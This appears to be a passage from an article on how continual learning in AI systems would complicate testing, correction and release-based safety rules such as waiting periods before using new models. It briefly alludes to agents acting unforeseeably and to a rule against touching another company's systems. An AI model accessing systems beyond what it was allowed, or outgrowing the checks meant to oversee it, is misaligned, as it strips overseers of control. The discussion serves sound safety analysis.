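Models with fixed weights are somewhat easier to test, but they are not fully predictable. OpenAI, for example, did not foresee what its agents would do in July. An efficient learner might also be easier to correct. If someone told it once not to touch another company's systems, and it generalized well, it might apply the rule everywhere, whereas a current model may need many examples. But it would have to learn the rule its teacher intended and keep following it as it learned other things.

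Current proposals for slowing AI would also need to change if systems learned continuously. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to Landymore, and OpenAI wants safeguards before each increase in intelligence. Both rules depend on a company knowing when it has a new model or is about to make one more intelligent. A system that learned continuously might become much more capable without any new release. Its developer would have to limit how much it could learn, or how many copies could share what they had learned, before someone tested it again.
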